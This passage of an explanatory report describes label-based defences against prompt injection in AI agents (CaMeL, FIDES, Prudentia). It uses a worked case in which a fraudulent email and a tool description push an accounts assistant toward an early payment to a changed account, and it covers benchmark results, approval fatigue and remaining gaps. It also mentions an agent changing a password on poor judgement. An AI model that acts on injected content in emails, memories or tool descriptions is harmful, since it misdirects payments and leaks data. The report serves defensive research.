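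The company allows a payment only if the combined label of its arguments is T. With account A, the label is T ⊔ T ⊔ T = T, and the payment function runs. With account B, it is T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U, and the code blocks the payment. It would do so even if the new number were genuine, and however convincing the email was. The number stays labelled U even if a model summarises or reformats it. This closes the route that false corrections took in the experiments of Watson and colleagues.

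A second kind of label protects secrets by listing the people who may read a piece of data. If a text draws on two documents, only people who may read both can read the text. Say that Maria and Jonas may read a rival supplier's price list, and Maria and Petra may read a budget. Then

{Maria, Jonas} ∩ {Maria, Petra} = {Maria},

and the application blocks any email that would send a summary of the two to Harlow.

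### Labels as a record of origin

Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. Combining two values merges their lists, so a value made from Maria's request and Harlow's email has the label {Maria, Harlow}. If the application saves each payment's label, an investigator starts with a list of everyone who could have written the data behind the payment.

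The list is short when ordinary code moved the value, as with an account number passed directly from the register to the payment function. It is longer when a model produced the value, because the software can't determine which passages the model relied on and therefore merges the labels of the entire context. For the early payment in July, with 20 passages in the context, the label would list everyone who wrote any of them. The investigator would still need context attribution to find out which passages mattered.

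The record can also omit someone who influenced an action. In Maria's program, the email determines whether the payment happens, but the supplier's name, the account and the amount all come from elsewhere, so a label on those three arguments wouldn't include Harlow. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies of this kind, which run through a condition.

### What the checks cost

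The simplest way to use labels is to give the whole conversation one label. Once the assistant has read a single email, everything it does is treated as untrusted, and the rules block most of its tools. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, delays this by keeping untrusted results in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or query a quarantined model about its contents and get back only a restricted answer. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little to hold an injected instruction. The planning model can also read the variable directly, but the conversation is then labelled untrusted.

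The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without security checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections and FIDES carried out 21. Neither carried out any with the checks on, so hiding data in variables mainly helps recover usefulness lost to the checks. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
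|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The checks are designed to block these tasks, even though the tasks resemble what Maria wants her assistant to do. In the travel tasks, the problem was that GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. The checks did not contribute, because the rules allowed many travel tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

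There is less evidence on how much time and money these defenses take. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that existing methods of tracking information add substantial delays, and that developers still lack principled ways to relax a label when it is safe. In FIDES, every question to the quarantined model adds a step, and Costa and colleagues hadn't tried to make the system efficient.

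*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found no such overhead in a test on simulated websites. Its agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but also tells the planning model about the labels and rules, so it can avoid plans the checks would block. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and website, Prudentia and an ordinary agent both took about 7.1 turns per task. Injections diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the combination, and never diverted Prudentia. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so Prudentia never had to open untrusted text.

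### Asking a person

Kolluri and colleagues also object to the way researchers usually measure lost usefulness. In earlier AgentDojo tests of CaMeL and FIDES, defended agents completed up to 30% fewer tasks, but the tests compared a defended agent working alone with an undefended one that could do anything. Real agents rarely have that freedom. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, can read without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. If a company already requires approval for every payment, labels can reduce the number of requests by identifying payments that are safe to make without approval.

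Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the tasks that agents completed, out of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. These results are for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when an action fails a label check | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
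| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Limiting the number of approval requests matters because people who receive too many stop reading them. If one payment request in 500 is fraudulent, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99.8% of the time and may go months without a sign that anything is wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list tired or overloaded reviewers as a safety risk in their own right.

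Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a source instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, Maria can endorse the email once rather than approve ten separate actions, and the assistant then treats its contents as trusted. Endorsing the email is riskier, because the endorsement also covers anything in it that she overlooked.

Instead of testing with real people, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every harmful one. The table therefore shows how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not how well that person would decide. Attackers may also try to influence what an approval request displays. The researchers suggest showing the data's label and origin, but leave the screen's design to future work.

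### What the rules still allow

According to Damianakis and Psounis, even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only which actions an agent takes and where data flows. The model can still confuse instructions with data. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could still cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary. Maria could ask for a summary of suppliers' complaints and receive one that leaves out the worst, even though every tool call followed the rules. The company could forbid messages that contain anything untrusted, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of an email.

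A permitted action can also be based on bad judgement. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES changed it because one payment was large, without reading the payment's description. If it had read the untrusted description, the checks would have blocked the change.

The guarantees also depend on what the designers decided to trust. CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all trust the user's message and the tools, including their descriptions. Of the four passages that favoured paying Harlow early in July, these designs would keep Harlow's email away from the planning model but let through PayBridge's recommendation of same-day payment, because it is in a tool description. The saved memory about Maria's preferences would also get through if the developer treated memories as part of her request.

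Somebody has to make these decisions for every source and tool. Costa and colleagues recorded zero successful injections, which shows that the code enforces its rules. But they could label as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, and a company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. For the accounts department, the policy store is hard to label. The assistant will act on an outdated page or a colleague's pasting mistake if the store is trusted, but if it is untrusted, the assistant can't act on the company's own payment policy without asking someone.

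CaMeL also needs a description of the format of every tool's results, because the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues regard this as a modest, one-time job. The rules need more upkeep because they have to change with the company's tools and staff. In September 2026, OWASP took over an Agent Control Standard meant to help companies enforce rules while an agent runs. There is little evidence from companies that have tried this. All the test results above come from simulated tasks, and only two of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed dealt with running agents in practice.
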